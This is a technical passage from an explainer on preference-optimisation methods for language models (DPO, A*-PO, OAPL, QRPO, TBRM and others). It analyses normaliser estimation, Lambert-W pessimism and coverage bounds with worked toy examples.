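The second row is the policy that gradient descent reached from π_ref, and the third is π*. The second-row policy improves on π_ref, for which J = 0.6. But zero loss doesn't guarantee improvement, because J drops below 0.6 when π(C) is under about 0.04 or over about 0.66. At π(C) = 0.9, the average reward is 1.87, higher than under π*, but the divergence from π_ref is 1.77, so J ≈ 0.10.

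This assumes that C is the best response. The data, and therefore the loss, would be the same if C's reward were −2, but J at π(C) = 0.9 would then be about −3.50. More labels on A and B wouldn't help, because they would only improve the estimate of a ratio that is already correct. A single comparison of C with A or B, with an exact reward difference, would distinguish the two cases.

### Why chosen and rejected responses can both become less likely

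DPO training often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses. The loss depends only on the gap between their two log-ratios, so it can decrease even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

In the last row of the table, an extreme case, B's probability drops from 0.4 under π_ref to 0.069, and A's from 0.5 to 0.031. B's log-ratio is −1.765 and A's is −2.765, so the gap is 1, as the regression requires. Every zero-loss policy with π(C) above about 0.42 makes both A and B less likely than they are under π_ref.

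The correct policy can do the same, so this is not necessarily a failure. π* raises the probability of a response only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x). In the toy case with β = 0.5, that threshold is 1.094, above the rewards of both A and B. π* therefore lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.056 and that of B from 0.4 to 0.332, and moves the difference to C.

There is also a more general reason to expect falling probabilities. If we average the log-ratio over responses from π_ref, we get

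E_{y∼π_ref} log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref‖π),

which is negative for every policy except π_ref itself. So if developers sample both responses from π_ref, the average log-probability over chosen and rejected responses together has to fall. In the toy case at β = 1, with pairs from π_ref and Bradley–Terry raters, the exact target policy lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 0.057 on average and that of the rejected response by 0.431. The chosen average falls because A often counts as the chosen response, either because it beat B or C by chance or because both draws were A.

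Song and colleagues criticise an earlier explanation of the joint fall, which assumed that π_ref's responses have the same distribution as the preferred ones. Under that assumption, the identity above is enough to imply that the chosen average falls. They think it more realistic to assume that π_ref generated, or at least could have generated, both responses in a pair. They suggest instead that the model may be generalising correctly to a better response that isn't in the data.

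Their example has three responses with two features each: y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (½, ½) and y₃ = (0, 1). π_ref is uniform, the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features up to a constant, and the data compare only y₁ and y₂. For the argument to work, the reward has to be 1 times the first feature plus 10 times the second, which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (Song and colleagues print the weights in the opposite order, but then y₁ would be the best response and its probability would rise.)

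The data show that y₂ is better than y₁ by 4.5. In a linear model, the step from y₂ to y₃ changes the features by the same amount, so y₃ is also better than y₂ by 4.5. At β = 1 the fitted policy is the correct target. It gives y₃ a probability of 0.989 and lowers y₁ to about 0.0001. It also lowers y₂ from 0.333 to 0.011, even though raters usually preferred y₂.

The comparison graph still has two groups here, but the regression recovers the intended policy because the linear model has only one free parameter on these responses, and one comparison is enough to determine it. The graph must be connected when the model can adjust every response separately. A more restricted model can identify the policy with fewer comparisons if its restrictions are true.

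Song and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 labelled pairs from the first 50 responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and an online method with a learned reward lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the unseen best response.

They then removed the features, so that training on one response gave no information about any other. This time there were 500 responses with random rewards, and the 10,000 pairs covered only half of them. After 5,000 iterations DPO had raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no evidence about which of those responses were good. The loss allows this rise but doesn't require it, since plain gradient descent in the toy case slightly lowered the probability of C, from 0.1 to 0.094.

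The case for a beneficial fall therefore rests on the generalisation being right. Suppose the toy model assumes that rewards rise in equal steps from A to B to C. Training on the comparison of A and B would then recover π*. But if C's true reward were 0, the model would learn the same policy from the same data, and J would be 0.209, compared with 0.4 for the untrained reference policy. We can't distinguish these cases from falling probabilities alone. We also need to know which responses gained probability and how good they are.

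### Positive probability does not put a response in the data

A language model uses a softmax to turn its scores into probabilities. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so every token, and therefore every finite response, has positive probability. Zhang's coverage condition therefore holds in theory if the sampler and the anchor are both ordinary language models. It can fail under truncated sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens altogether.

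In practice, a finite data set omits almost all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible responses of just 20 tokens. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that existing offline methods need data that uniformly cover the whole space of prompts and responses to converge to the optimal policy, a condition they consider extremely hard to satisfy.

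Even in the toy case, a pair drawn from π_ref has only an 18% chance of comparing C with another response. There is a 42% chance that both responses are the same, which gives the regression no information, and a 40% chance that the pair compares A with B. If a response has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 draws on the same prompt have about a 1% chance of including it.

Zero loss on a training set is a much weaker condition than the zero population loss in Zhang's theorem. Many policies fit the training set perfectly, and the initialisation, the optimiser and the way the model generalises determine which of them training produces.

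Real training doesn't reach zero population loss either. Song and colleagues observe that the usual equivalence claim between DPO and RLHF assumes the implicit reward is correct on every response, but supervised learning can at best make it accurate on average over the training distribution. In their example, π_ref gives positive probability to only two of three responses, and the trained policy's implicit rewards are slightly too low on both. With β = 1 and an error of 0.01 on each, the mean squared error is 0.0001, but the two probabilities sum to 0.99 and the remaining 1% goes to the third response. Since π_ref gives that response zero probability, J = −∞.

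A softmax reference policy keeps the KL divergence finite, but it can still be large. Suppose the third response has 100 tokens and π_ref gives each token a probability of 0.135. The response then has a total probability of about e^(−200), and putting 1% of the policy on it adds about 1.9 to the KL divergence. In the toy case, a penalty of that size would exceed the difference in reward between A and B, even though the training loss would be nearly optimal.

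## What happens when the loss uses single responses instead of pairs?

Pairs remove Z(x), but they require two scored responses to every prompt. Getting both takes a lot of compute when a response is a long session with tools, and is impossible when the data contain one worked solution per problem. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, also object that a pairwise loss may lower the probability of one response even when both are better than what the model currently writes.

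The alternative is to fit the equation for each response directly:

L_single = (β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y) + V(x))².

Here V(x) takes the place of β log Z(x), which many papers call the optimal soft value V*(x). In the toy case with β = 1, V*(x) is 0.844. The methods below differ mainly in how they get V(x).

### Estimating the normaliser from samples

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the anchor, so we can estimate it by sampling. Draw N responses to the prompt, score them, and compute

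V̂(x) = β log[ (1/N) Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/β) ].

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds A*-PO on this estimate, where A* = r − V* is the optimal advantage. The first stage draws eight responses per prompt from π_ref and stores V̂(x). This stage needs no gradients, so fast generation software can run it in parallel. In the second stage, the current policy generates one response per prompt and is updated with a few gradient steps on L_single, with the anchor fixed at π_ref.

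*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell et al., 2026) introduces OAPL, which keeps this loss but trains on older responses. Its anchor is the copy of the model in the generation software, which lags behind the trained policy. That copy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and OAPL uses the same group to compute V̂(x) and to train the policy. After a fixed number of steps, OAPL copies the trained parameters into the generation software and empties the response buffer, so each estimate uses responses from only one version of the model. OAPL does not penalise moving away from the original π_ref.

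CBPO, the method of Cheng and colleagues that mixes another model's solutions with old and new responses, also needs a normaliser. Its loss is L_single divided by β²:

L_CBPO = (log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β + log Ẑ(x))².

In their main experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they compute Ẑ(x) from 24 responses sampled from π_ref and freeze it before training. They sample at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens, because excluding them would add a further bias to the estimate.

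### How the estimate goes wrong

The sample average Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of Z, but log Ẑ is a biased estimate of log Z because the logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives E[log Ẑ] ≤ log Z. In the toy example, the estimate from one sample is that response's reward, which averages 0.6 instead of 0.844. With two samples, the average is 0.701.

Cheng and colleagues bound the shortfall for K reference samples:

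0 ≤ log Z(x) − E[log Ẑ(x)] ≤ σ² / (2Ka²),

where σ² is the variance of exp(r/β) under π_ref and a is a lower bound on exp(r/β). In the toy case σ² ≈ 3.50 and a = 1, so with 24 samples the bias is at most 0.073. The actual figure is nearer 0.013, since the bound assumes the worst possible curvature. If the reference samples are also training responses, the estimate and the gradient become correlated. The extra error is again of order 1/K, and leaving each response out of its own estimate removes it.

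Despite the 1/K rate, the error can be large when β is small, because σ² can then be enormous. Take a maths problem that π_ref solves 5% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the true V* is 0.70, but there is a 29% chance that 24 samples contain no correct answer, in which case V̂ = 0. Brantley and colleagues therefore assume that π_ref's chance of success on every prompt exceeds some positive number. They consider this realistic because they don't expect this kind of training to solve problems that the model fails 50 times out of 50. They also allow discarding prompts on which every sample failed.

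Z(x) is harder to estimate when rewards have a long upper tail. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples if rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1.

Noisy rewards cause a separate bias in the opposite direction. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise with mean zero. The noise averages out of a reward difference, so a squared loss with noisy targets has the same minimiser as one with exact targets. But the noise doesn't average out of exp(r/β), because overestimates raise the exponential by more than underestimates lower it. Gaussian noise with standard deviation s raises the estimate of β log Z(x) by s²/(2β), however many samples we draw. For s = 0.5, the increase is 0.125 at β = 1 and 1.25 at β = 0.1.

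The mean-zero condition matters for pairs too. If an automatic checker mislabels 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the average reward difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.8, and using a pairwise loss does not remove that error.

### Why a wrong constant changes the policy

A wrong V(x) shifts every target for a prompt by the same amount, and no policy can fit the shifted targets exactly because its probabilities must sum to one. With V = 0.6 in the toy case, a perfect fit would require multiplying every probability in π* by e^0.244 ≈ 1.277, which would make them sum to 1.277. The policy therefore cannot fit all three equations, and the loss determines which ones it misses by most.

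To find the minimum, let e(y) be the residual, the quantity inside the square in L_single. Raising π(y) by a small amount raises e(y) by β/π(y) times that amount, and changes the average loss at a rate of 2βμ(y)e(y)/π(y). At an interior minimum, moving probability from one response to another cannot reduce the loss, so this rate must be the same for every response. Therefore

e(y) = −βτ π(y|x)/μ(y|x)

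for some number τ that depends only on the prompt. If V = β log Z, then τ = 0 and the policy is π*. Otherwise the residual is proportional to π/μ, and the largest errors fall on the responses that the policy favours most relative to the data.

So the minimiser depends on the sampling distribution, even with unlimited data and full coverage. With V = 0.6 and data from π_ref, the minimiser gives C a probability of 0.26. If C makes up 80% of the data, and A and B 10% each, it gives C 0.39. The target policy gives C 0.318 in both cases.

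The exception is when μ is the current policy. Then π/μ = 1 for every response, all the residuals are equal, and π = π* whatever V is. The constant works like an ordinary baseline in policy gradient, which affects the noise in the updates but not where they stop. A*-PO draws its training responses from the current policy, so the exception applies to it as long as it takes few steps on each batch. It does not apply to OAPL and CBPO, which reuse older responses.

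### The Lambert-W target

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, solve the case in which μ is the anchor, as in OAPL. Write ρ for the ratio of the policy's probability to the anchor's. The condition above becomes

log ρ(y) + τρ(y) = (r(x,y) − V(x))/β,

and when τ > 0 its solution is

ρ(y) = (1/τ) W₀(τ exp[(r(x,y) − V(x))/β]).

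W₀ is the principal branch of the Lambert W function, so w = W₀(z) satisfies w·e^w = z. τ takes the value that makes the policy sum to one.

For the toy case with β = 1 and data from π_ref, three choices of V give these policies:

| V | τ | Policy (A, B, C) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, the mean reward | 0.168 | (0.252, 0.486, 0.261) | 0.836 |
| 0.844, the correct value | 0 | (0.215, 0.467, 0.318) | 0.844 |
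| 1.0 | −0.084 | (0.190, 0.439, 0.371) | 0.838 |

For V = 0.6, the first row has a lower average squared error than π*. All three residuals at π* are −0.244, so the average squared error is 0.060. In the first row the residuals are −0.085, −0.204 and −0.439, and the average is 0.040.

When V is too low, τ is positive and the policy is more conservative than π*. Sakhi and colleagues call this the pessimistic regime. W₀ is nearly linear close to zero and logarithmic for large arguments, so the ratio is roughly exponential in the advantage for responses with low advantages, but grows about linearly with it for very good responses. The exponential formula returns when V is exactly right and τ = 0, but even a small error in V makes τ positive or negative.

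When V is too high, τ is negative and the policy overshoots π*. The policy also becomes more sensitive to errors, because ρ changes with (r − V)/β at the rate ρ/(1 + τρ), and the denominator can approach zero when τ is negative. If V is far enough above the correct value, the principal-branch solution no longer exists.

The errors in the table lower J by less than 0.01, but their effect is unusually small at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the correct value is 1.770 and π* gives C a probability of 0.9998. Using the mean reward of 0.6 instead produces a policy of roughly (0.001, 0.542, 0.457), which puts more than half the probability on the second-best response and lowers J from 1.77 to 1.37.

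### Why A*-PO and OAPL use two temperatures

The derivations above use a single β. In practice, A*-PO and OAPL use β in the regression and a larger value, β_V, to compute V̂(x). A*-PO sets β = 0.001 and β_V = 0.5.

Brantley and colleagues explain that a large β_V gives a smoother estimate of V*, while a small β relaxes the KL penalty so the policy can improve the reward further. Ritter and colleagues also say that β smooths the estimate. V̂ approaches the highest reward in the sample as β approaches zero, and the average reward as β grows.

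Sakhi and colleagues think the second temperature instead makes the method pessimistic, although it wasn't designed to be. V̂ falls towards the mean reward as β_V rises, so a large β_V gives a constant that is too low for the regression's β. They show that a large enough β_V makes τ positive, which puts the method in the pessimistic regime.

They also argue that OAPL with a single temperature falls into the negative regime for any finite group. OAPL's group includes the response it is training on, so a high-reward response raises its own V̂. This outweighs the downward bias of V̂, which alone would make τ positive. In the toy case, the advantages of A, B and C are −0.844, 0.156 and 1.156 with the exact V*, but with groups of two they shrink to averages of −0.391, 0.128 and 0.435. The π_ref-weighted sum of the exponentials of these averages is 0.947, which is below one, so τ is negative.

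But the resulting policy is about (0.350, 0.482, 0.168), which is closer to π_ref than π* is. A negative τ makes the policy more aggressive than the exponential of the shrunken advantages, but not necessarily more aggressive than π*, so the claim that OAPL's nominal target is too aggressive needs qualifying.

A small β also changes the balance of the updates. Suppose two of a group of four answers are correct and β = 0.001. With β as the only temperature, V̂ ≈ 0.9993, so the correct answers have an advantage of 0.0007 and the wrong ones −0.9993. Almost all of the first update then lowers the probability of the wrong answers, and where that probability goes depends on how the model generalises. With β_V = 0.5, the advantages are 0.283 and −0.717. They approach 0.5 and −0.5 as β_V grows.

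Instead of a second temperature, Sakhi and colleagues propose the advantage

r_i − r̄ + β,

where r̄ is the group's mean reward. This amounts to setting V = r̄ − β, and they prove that it guarantees τ ≥ 1. The policy is cautious by design: with the exact mean reward in the toy case at β = 1, C gets only 0.175. Cao and colleagues prove a coverage guarantee for a related deliberate shift in the baseline.

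Sakhi and colleagues train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the DeepScaleR maths problems in groups of four responses. They compare single-temperature OAPL with their own advantage and leave the rest of the regression unchanged. They measure accuracy on four sets of maths problems and the entropy of the responses, which drops when a model keeps producing the same text.

They tried β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 with training responses from a checkpoint up to 32 steps old. Their method remained stable at all three values, but OAPL became unstable at the small ones, where its entropy fell rapidly and its accuracy was lower. They then varied the lag between 32, 128 and 256 steps. Their method was more stable as the lag grew, whereas OAPL's entropy either collapsed or rose erratically, and its accuracy fell in both cases.

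These runs are good evidence that the choice of constant matters for stale data and that using one small β for both jobs is risky. They don't show that the new advantage beats OAPL as Ritter and colleagues use it, because the baseline has one temperature instead of two. Ritter and colleagues report effective training at lags of more than 400 steps.

The pessimism account also fits A*-PO less well. In an ablation, Brantley and colleagues lowered β_V from infinity to 1/8, and accuracy on a standard set of maths problems improved at each reduction. They suspect that values below 1/8 would hurt, because V̂ would become too optimistic for the model to reach. If the benefit came only from staying close to the mean reward, the largest values of β_V should have done best. But A*-PO trains on fresh responses, so its V̂ acts mainly as a baseline, and the Lambert-W analysis applies only to the extent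 that each batch goes stale.

### Fitting the constant along with the policy

We can also avoid estimating Z(x) by treating V(x) as a free parameter. For a fixed policy, the V(x) that minimises the average of L_single is the mean of g(y), the reward minus the implicit reward, over the training responses. Statisticians call the next step profiling: substitute the best intercept back into the loss and minimise what remains. What remains is the variance that the group-mean baseline also minimises,

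L_var = E_x[ Var_{y∼μ}(g(y) | x) ].

As with pairs, only π* brings this loss to zero when the data have full coverage.

When the anchor is also the sampler, Zhang shows that the best intercept equals the mean reward plus β KL(μ‖π). In the toy case, the intercept starts at 0.6, because the divergence is zero when π = π_ref. It is 0.768 at the policy in the first row of the table above and 0.6 + 0.244 = 0.844 at π*. The mean reward is therefore the right constant only at the first step. At the first-row policy, g is 0.685 for A, 0.804 for B and 1.039 for C. Their variance is 0.011, so training continues until all three are equal, which happens only at π*.

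This distinction is easy to miss in code because both versions subtract a group mean. Subtracting only the mean reward leads to the Lambert-W policy, while subtracting the current mean of g leads to π*.

Tang and colleagues (2025) use the variance as a training loss in AGRO, according to Cao and colleagues. For m responses to a prompt, the sample version is

L_AGRO = (1/(m − 1)) Σ_j (g(y_j) − ḡ)²,

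where ḡ is the group's mean. With two responses this equals (g(y₁) − g(y₂))²/2, which is the pairwise squared loss again. With one response there is nothing to compare, and Zhang notes that profiling within a group of one fails. The free intercept absorbs the entire error, so the loss is zero for every policy.

Direct reward optimisation (DRO), from Richemond and colleagues (2024), gets round this with a second network that predicts V(x) from the prompt. Matrenok and colleagues describe it as training the policy and the value network together on the single-response regression:

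L_DRO = (r(x,y) − V_φ(x) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²,

where φ denotes the value network's parameters. One response per prompt can now be enough, because what the network learns on one prompt carries over to similar ones. That is also the method's weakness. A network flexible enough to memorise a separate constant for each prompt would absorb all the errors, while one that predicts V(x) badly would leave the distortion proportional to π/μ. And developers have to train an extra network, which Matrenok and colleagues count against DRO because it loses the simplicity of methods such as DPO.

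Path consistency learning, which Nachum and colleagues published in 2017, applies the same idea to parts of a sequence. Cheng and colleagues describe it as enforcing consistency over multi-step paths, whether the data are on-policy or off-policy. In KL-regularised form, for any stretch of text that starts at s and ends at s′, the condition is

V(s) = reward in the stretch − β × log-ratio of the stretch + V(s′).

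If the stretch is the whole response, V(s′) = 0 and we recover the equation for a single response.

Trajectory Bellman residual minimisation (TBRM), from Yuan and colleagues (2025), looks quite different but leads to nearly the same loss. The model assigns a score f(s,a) to every possible next token a after the text s, and these scores define

V_f(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(f(s,a)/β),

π_f(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp([f(s,a) − V_f(s)]/β).

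The Bellman residual of a token is its score minus the sum of its immediate reward and the value V_f of the text that follows. TBRM adds up the residuals of all the tokens in a response and squares the total:

L_TBRM = (Σ_h [f(s_h,a_h) − r_h − V_f(s_{h+1})])².

From the formula for π_f, each f(s_h,a_h) equals β times that token's log-ratio plus V_f(s_h). After substitution, V_f(s_h) cancels against the V_f(s_h) subtracted at the previous token. Only the first value survives:

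L_TBRM = (β log[π_f(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y) + V_f(x))².

This is DRO's loss with the value computed from the model's own scores, so no second network is necessary.

Adding a constant to all the scores for the first token changes V_f(x) but not the policy. Cao and colleagues prove that if the model can make this adjustment separately for every prompt, TBRM and the variance loss have the same minimising policies. The equivalence holds only when transitions are deterministic, since otherwise the values don't cancel along the response.

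### Replacing rewards with quantiles

QRPO, the method of Matrenok and colleagues, changes the reward so that Z is known in advance. They observe that Z(x) depends only on the distribution of rewards under π_ref, so the sum over all possible texts isn't really the obstacle. If we knew that distribution, we could calculate Z(x) exactly. QRPO therefore replaces each reward with its quantile, the chance that a response from π_ref scores no higher:

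q(x,y) = P_{y′∼π_ref}( r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y) ).

If the original rewards have a continuous distribution, the quantiles of π_ref's own responses are uniform between 0 and 1. The normaliser is then the same for every prompt:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The loss on a single response is

L_QRPO = (q(x,y) − β log[β(exp(1/β) − 1)] − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])².

At β = 0.1, β log Z ≈ 0.770. Matrenok and colleagues drop the −1 for numerical stability, which makes almost no difference when β is this small.

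QRPO still needs samples to estimate q(x,y). It generates between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt and computes the fraction whose rewards are no higher than r(x,y). This estimate is unbiased, lies between 0 and 1, and involves no exponentials of rare high rewards, so it is far less noisy than Ẑ. More reference samples steadily improved the results when the training responses also came from π_ref, but one to three were enough when the training responses came from a stronger model, because most of those responses had higher rewards than nearly all the reference responses.

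But QRPO fits a different policy from π*. Its target is π_ref exp(q/β)/Z, which depends on how a response's reward ranks among responses drawn from π_ref, not on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Matrenok and colleagues interpret this target as an approximation to drawing 1/β + 1 responses from π_ref, or 11 at β = 0.1, and keeping the best. They present ignoring the reward scale as an advantage because the same β then has a comparable meaning across tasks with very different rewards.

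The formula for Z also depends on the rewards being continuous, or close to it, but the toy case has only three reward levels. The quantiles of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and at β = 1 the true normaliser is 2.080, while the formula gives 1.718. Using the formula would make the constant too low by 0.19 and bring back the Lambert-W distortion. For rewards with few possible values, such as correct or incorrect, Matrenok and colleagues instead estimate the normaliser of the quantile rewards directly. With the exact value of 2.080, the toy target is (0.396, 0.473, 0.131), which gives C less than half its probability of 0.318 under π*.

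## How does regression error become lost reward?

No training run fits every response exactly, so we need to know how much a small error lowers J. An error can be negligible on average over the training data but large on average over the trained policy's responses.

### From training error to the gap in J

Call the trained policy π̂, and let e(y) = β log[π̂(y|x)/π*(y|x)]. This is the residual from the case where Z(x) is known. Pairwise and group-mean losses see only how e differs between responses to the same prompt, so what they measure is the variance of e. Four quantities lead from the data to the lost reward:

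1. The training error is the average squared error on the stored responses, which the optimiser tries to make small.
2. The population error, Var_μ(e), is what that average would be with unlimited new responses from μ.
3. The error under the policy is the same average over responses from π̂.
4. The gap J(π*) − J(π̂) is the lost reward, including the KL penalty.

Ordinary statistics can bound the population error on pairs. For a reward fitted to N preference labels, a lemma used by Song and colleagues bounds this error by a constant times κ² log(|R|/δ)/N, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |R| is the number of reward functions the model can represent, and κ measures how far the sigmoid is from a straight line. The typical error is the square root of the population error, so it shrinks like 1/√N. In DPO, R is the set of implicit rewards that the policies can express.

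The last step needs only algebra. By the KL gap identity, J(π*) − J(π̂) is the average of e over responses from π̂. The average of e over responses from π* is −β KL(π*‖π̂), which is never positive, so subtracting it can only increase the total:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e].

Song and colleagues derive the same inequality in terms of rewards. The first term is large when the implicit reward is too high on responses that π̂ now gives, and the second when it is too low on responses that π* would give. Pairs of responses are enough because adding a constant to e changes neither side of the inequality.

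Coverage enters at the step in between. Let c be the mean of e under μ. Then

E_π̂[(e − c)²] = E_μ[(π̂/μ)(e − c)²] ≤ Ĉ Var_μ(e), where Ĉ = max π̂(y|x)/μ(y|x).

The same argument works for π* with C* = max π*(y|x)/μ(y|x). An average is never larger than the root of the average square, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (√Ĉ + √C*) √Var_μ(e).

Suppose the toy data set contains C only 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B. Training at β = 1 produces the policy (0.126, 0.274, 0.600), which has the right ratio of B to A but gives C too much probability. Its implicit reward for C is too high by 1.17 relative to the other two. The population error is only 0.0135 because C is rare in the data, but the error under the policy itself is 0.328, about 24 times as large.

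The gap in J is 0.168. The bound gives 1.56, since Ĉ = 60 and C* ≈ 32. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which all the error is on the responses with the highest ratios.

### Three definitions of coverage

A coverage condition bounds the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) by a constant C. Definitions differ in which policies π must satisfy this bound. Song and colleagues take μ = π_ref, so the toy values below are for data from the reference policy.

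| Condition | Policies whose ratio must be at most C | Smallest C in the toy case at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy coverage | only π* | 3.2 |
| KL-ball coverage | every policy within a given KL divergence of π_ref | 3.7, for a divergence of 0.258 |
| Global coverage | every policy | 10 |

The 0.258 is the divergence of π* itself. The global constant comes from the policy that always answers C, an answer π_ref gives only a tenth of the time.

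If "every policy" includes those that always give the same response, the global constant is one divided by the probability of the rarest response, so it is at least the number of possible responses. For the 20-token responses counted earlier, it is at least 10^94. Global coverage always holds for a softmax reference policy and a finite set of responses, but a constant this large makes the resulting guarantee useless.

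### What DPO needs

Suppose DPO's implicit reward, with the right constant for each prompt, has a mean squared error of at most ε over responses from π_ref. Song and colleagues prove that under global coverage

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O(C_glo √ε).

The constant C_glo is outside the square root because the proof bounds the error on pairs of responses, and both responses in a pair change distribution. Subtracting the mean first, as above, replaces C_glo with its square root.

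Without global coverage, DPO can fail completely, as in the earlier example where π_ref never gives one of the responses and small errors on the other two led to J = −∞. IPO can fail even with no error. If π_ref splits its probability equally between two of the three responses, minimising the IPO loss exactly determines only the ratio between those two, and any remaining probability can go to the third.

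Both results show only that some policy satisfies the error condition and has J = −∞, not that gradient descent would find it. They also require a response with zero probability under π_ref, which is impossible if π_ref is a softmax.

Another of Song and colleagues' constructions does apply to a softmax. They use it to show that KL(π_ref‖π_DPO) can be arbitrarily large, but it also works for J. One response has probability 1/n⁴ under π_ref, and its implicit reward is too high by n. The implicit reward is exact for every other response. The mean squared error is then n²/n⁴ = 1/n², which goes to zero as n grows.

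Take n = 20 and β = 1, and suppose all the true rewards are equal. The rare response has probability 1 in 160,000, and the mean squared error is only 0.0025. But the policy multiplies the response's relative weight by e^20, or about 485 million, so it produces that response 99.97% of the time. J is then about 12 below its maximum.

When all rewards are equal, π* equals π_ref, so the single-policy constant is 1, its best possible value. π̂ still fails because the data fully cover π* but barely cover the response to which π̂ assigns too much probability.

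### What changes when the method controls KL on fresh samples

A reward model with the same error on the same response would mislead PPO in the same way. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and add the assumption that the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′. They consider this realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during online training. DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio with no comparable bound outside the data. In the last example, with true rewards of zero, clipping the reward model's scores to between −1 and 1 would give the rare response a probability of at most about 1 in 59,000.

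With bounded scores, the policy that exactly maximises the regularised objective for the learned reward satisfies

KL(π_RLHF‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

The policy's KL divergence from π_ref is its average score divided by β, minus log Z. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the reference policy's average score divided by β. Two average scores can differ by at most 2R′, so the policy stays inside a KL ball of radius 2R′/β, and coverage within that ball is enough. If the reward model's mean squared error under π_ref is ε, the gap in J is O(C_KL √ε), where C_KL is the coverage constant for that ball.

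C_KL is never larger than C_glo, so this guarantee is never worse than DPO's. But Song and colleagues point out that C_KL can be exponentially large. If a policy has divergence ε_KL and gives a response y with probability π(y), its ratio on y can be as high as about exp(ε_KL/π(y)). With a divergence of 2 and a response that the policy gives 10% of the time, the ratio can reach about e^20.

Long responses make the problem worse. In the earlier example of a 100-token response with probability e^(−200), giving it 1% of the policy's probability added only about 1.9 to the divergence, but the ratio is about 7×10^84. For that response, the KL-ball constant is only 100 times smaller than the global one.

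However, the policy in the theorem equals π_ref exp(r̂/β)/Z, where r̂ is the bounded learned reward, so its ratio to π_ref is at most exp(2R′/β) on every response. For R′ = 1 and β = 1, this limit is about 7.4, although other policies in the same KL ball have ratios above 10^84. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the limit to e^20, about 485 million.

So the advantage of fresh samples depends on how well the optimiser works. An exact maximiser has moderate ratios unless β is small. A real PPO run only approximates the maximiser, and a low measured KL divergence doesn't rule out a huge ratio on a few responses. Song and colleagues analyse the statistical error but not the optimisation.

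"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" conjectures that single-policy coverage is not enough for this kind of RLHF, because a KL penalty provides too little pessimism. It leaves open whether KL-ball coverage is necessary. Explicit pessimism can reduce the requirement to single-policy coverage, and the paper's hybrid method, HyPO, gives DPO the KL-ball guarantee by penalising divergence on newly sampled responses. Collecting new training data from the current policy moves the ratio Ĉ towards 1, its value when μ = π̂.

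### How the ratio grows with length

Suppose a policy gives each of the 200 tokens in a response a probability 5% higher than μ does. The probability ratio for the whole response is then 1.05^200, or about 17,000. Its square root is about 130, so a typical error of 0.01 in the implicit reward could become an error of 1.3 under the policy. With 1,000 tokens, the ratio would exceed 10^21.

The maximum ratio can exaggerate the danger, because the response that attains it may be very rare even under the new policy. An alternative is the χ² divergence,

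χ²(π‖μ) = E_μ[(π/μ − 1)²] = E_π[π/μ] − 1,

which depends on the average ratio. Imagine text made of two tokens that μ always gives with equal probability, while π gives the first one 52.5% of the time. The maximum ratio over 200 tokens is still 17,000, for a response that repeats the first token throughout. But the χ² divergence is only 0.65, since most responses contain a mixture of both tokens and their ratios are modest.

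Cao and colleagues use this measure in their Theorem 3, which covers the loss that minimises the variance of reward minus implicit reward within each prompt. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the policy with the lowest training loss satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ (H + B) √[(1 + C_χ²) log(|Π|/ζ) / n].

Here n is the number of prompts, H is the number of tokens in a response, |Π| is the number of policies in the model class, and ≲ hides a constant. The theorem makes these assumptions:

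- The class contains π* and is finite.
- For every policy in the class, the χ² divergences from μ, summed over the H token positions, total at most C_χ². Each position's term compares the distributions of the text up to that point.
- For every policy, prompt and response that π_ref can produce, β times the log-ratio lies between −B and B.
- Transitions are deterministic, and the reward at each token is between 0 and 1.

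The gap in J shrinks like n^(−1/2), where n is the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. The population squared error shrinks faster, like 1/n, because π* has zero loss on every training set when rewards are exact. Converting squared error to a gap in J takes a square root, which gives the slower rate. The number of responses per prompt doesn't appear in the bound, although the method needs at least two.

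For the two-token policy, the sum of the χ² divergences over all 200 positions is about 60, which is manageable. But the condition applies to every policy in the class. If the class also contains a policy that always writes the first token, the last term alone is 2^200 − 1. Averaging the ratio therefore helps with policies near μ but does little for a class as flexible as that of language models.

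The bounded log-ratio assumption rules out DPO's rare-response failure at large n by excluding policies with extreme implicit rewards. The target policy π* satisfies the assumption with B = H, because its implicit reward is the total reward minus the optimal soft value, and both are between 0 and H. Developers could in principle discard every policy that violates this limit without losing π*. Cao and colleagues note that an ordinary language model class doesn't satisfy the assumption automatically.

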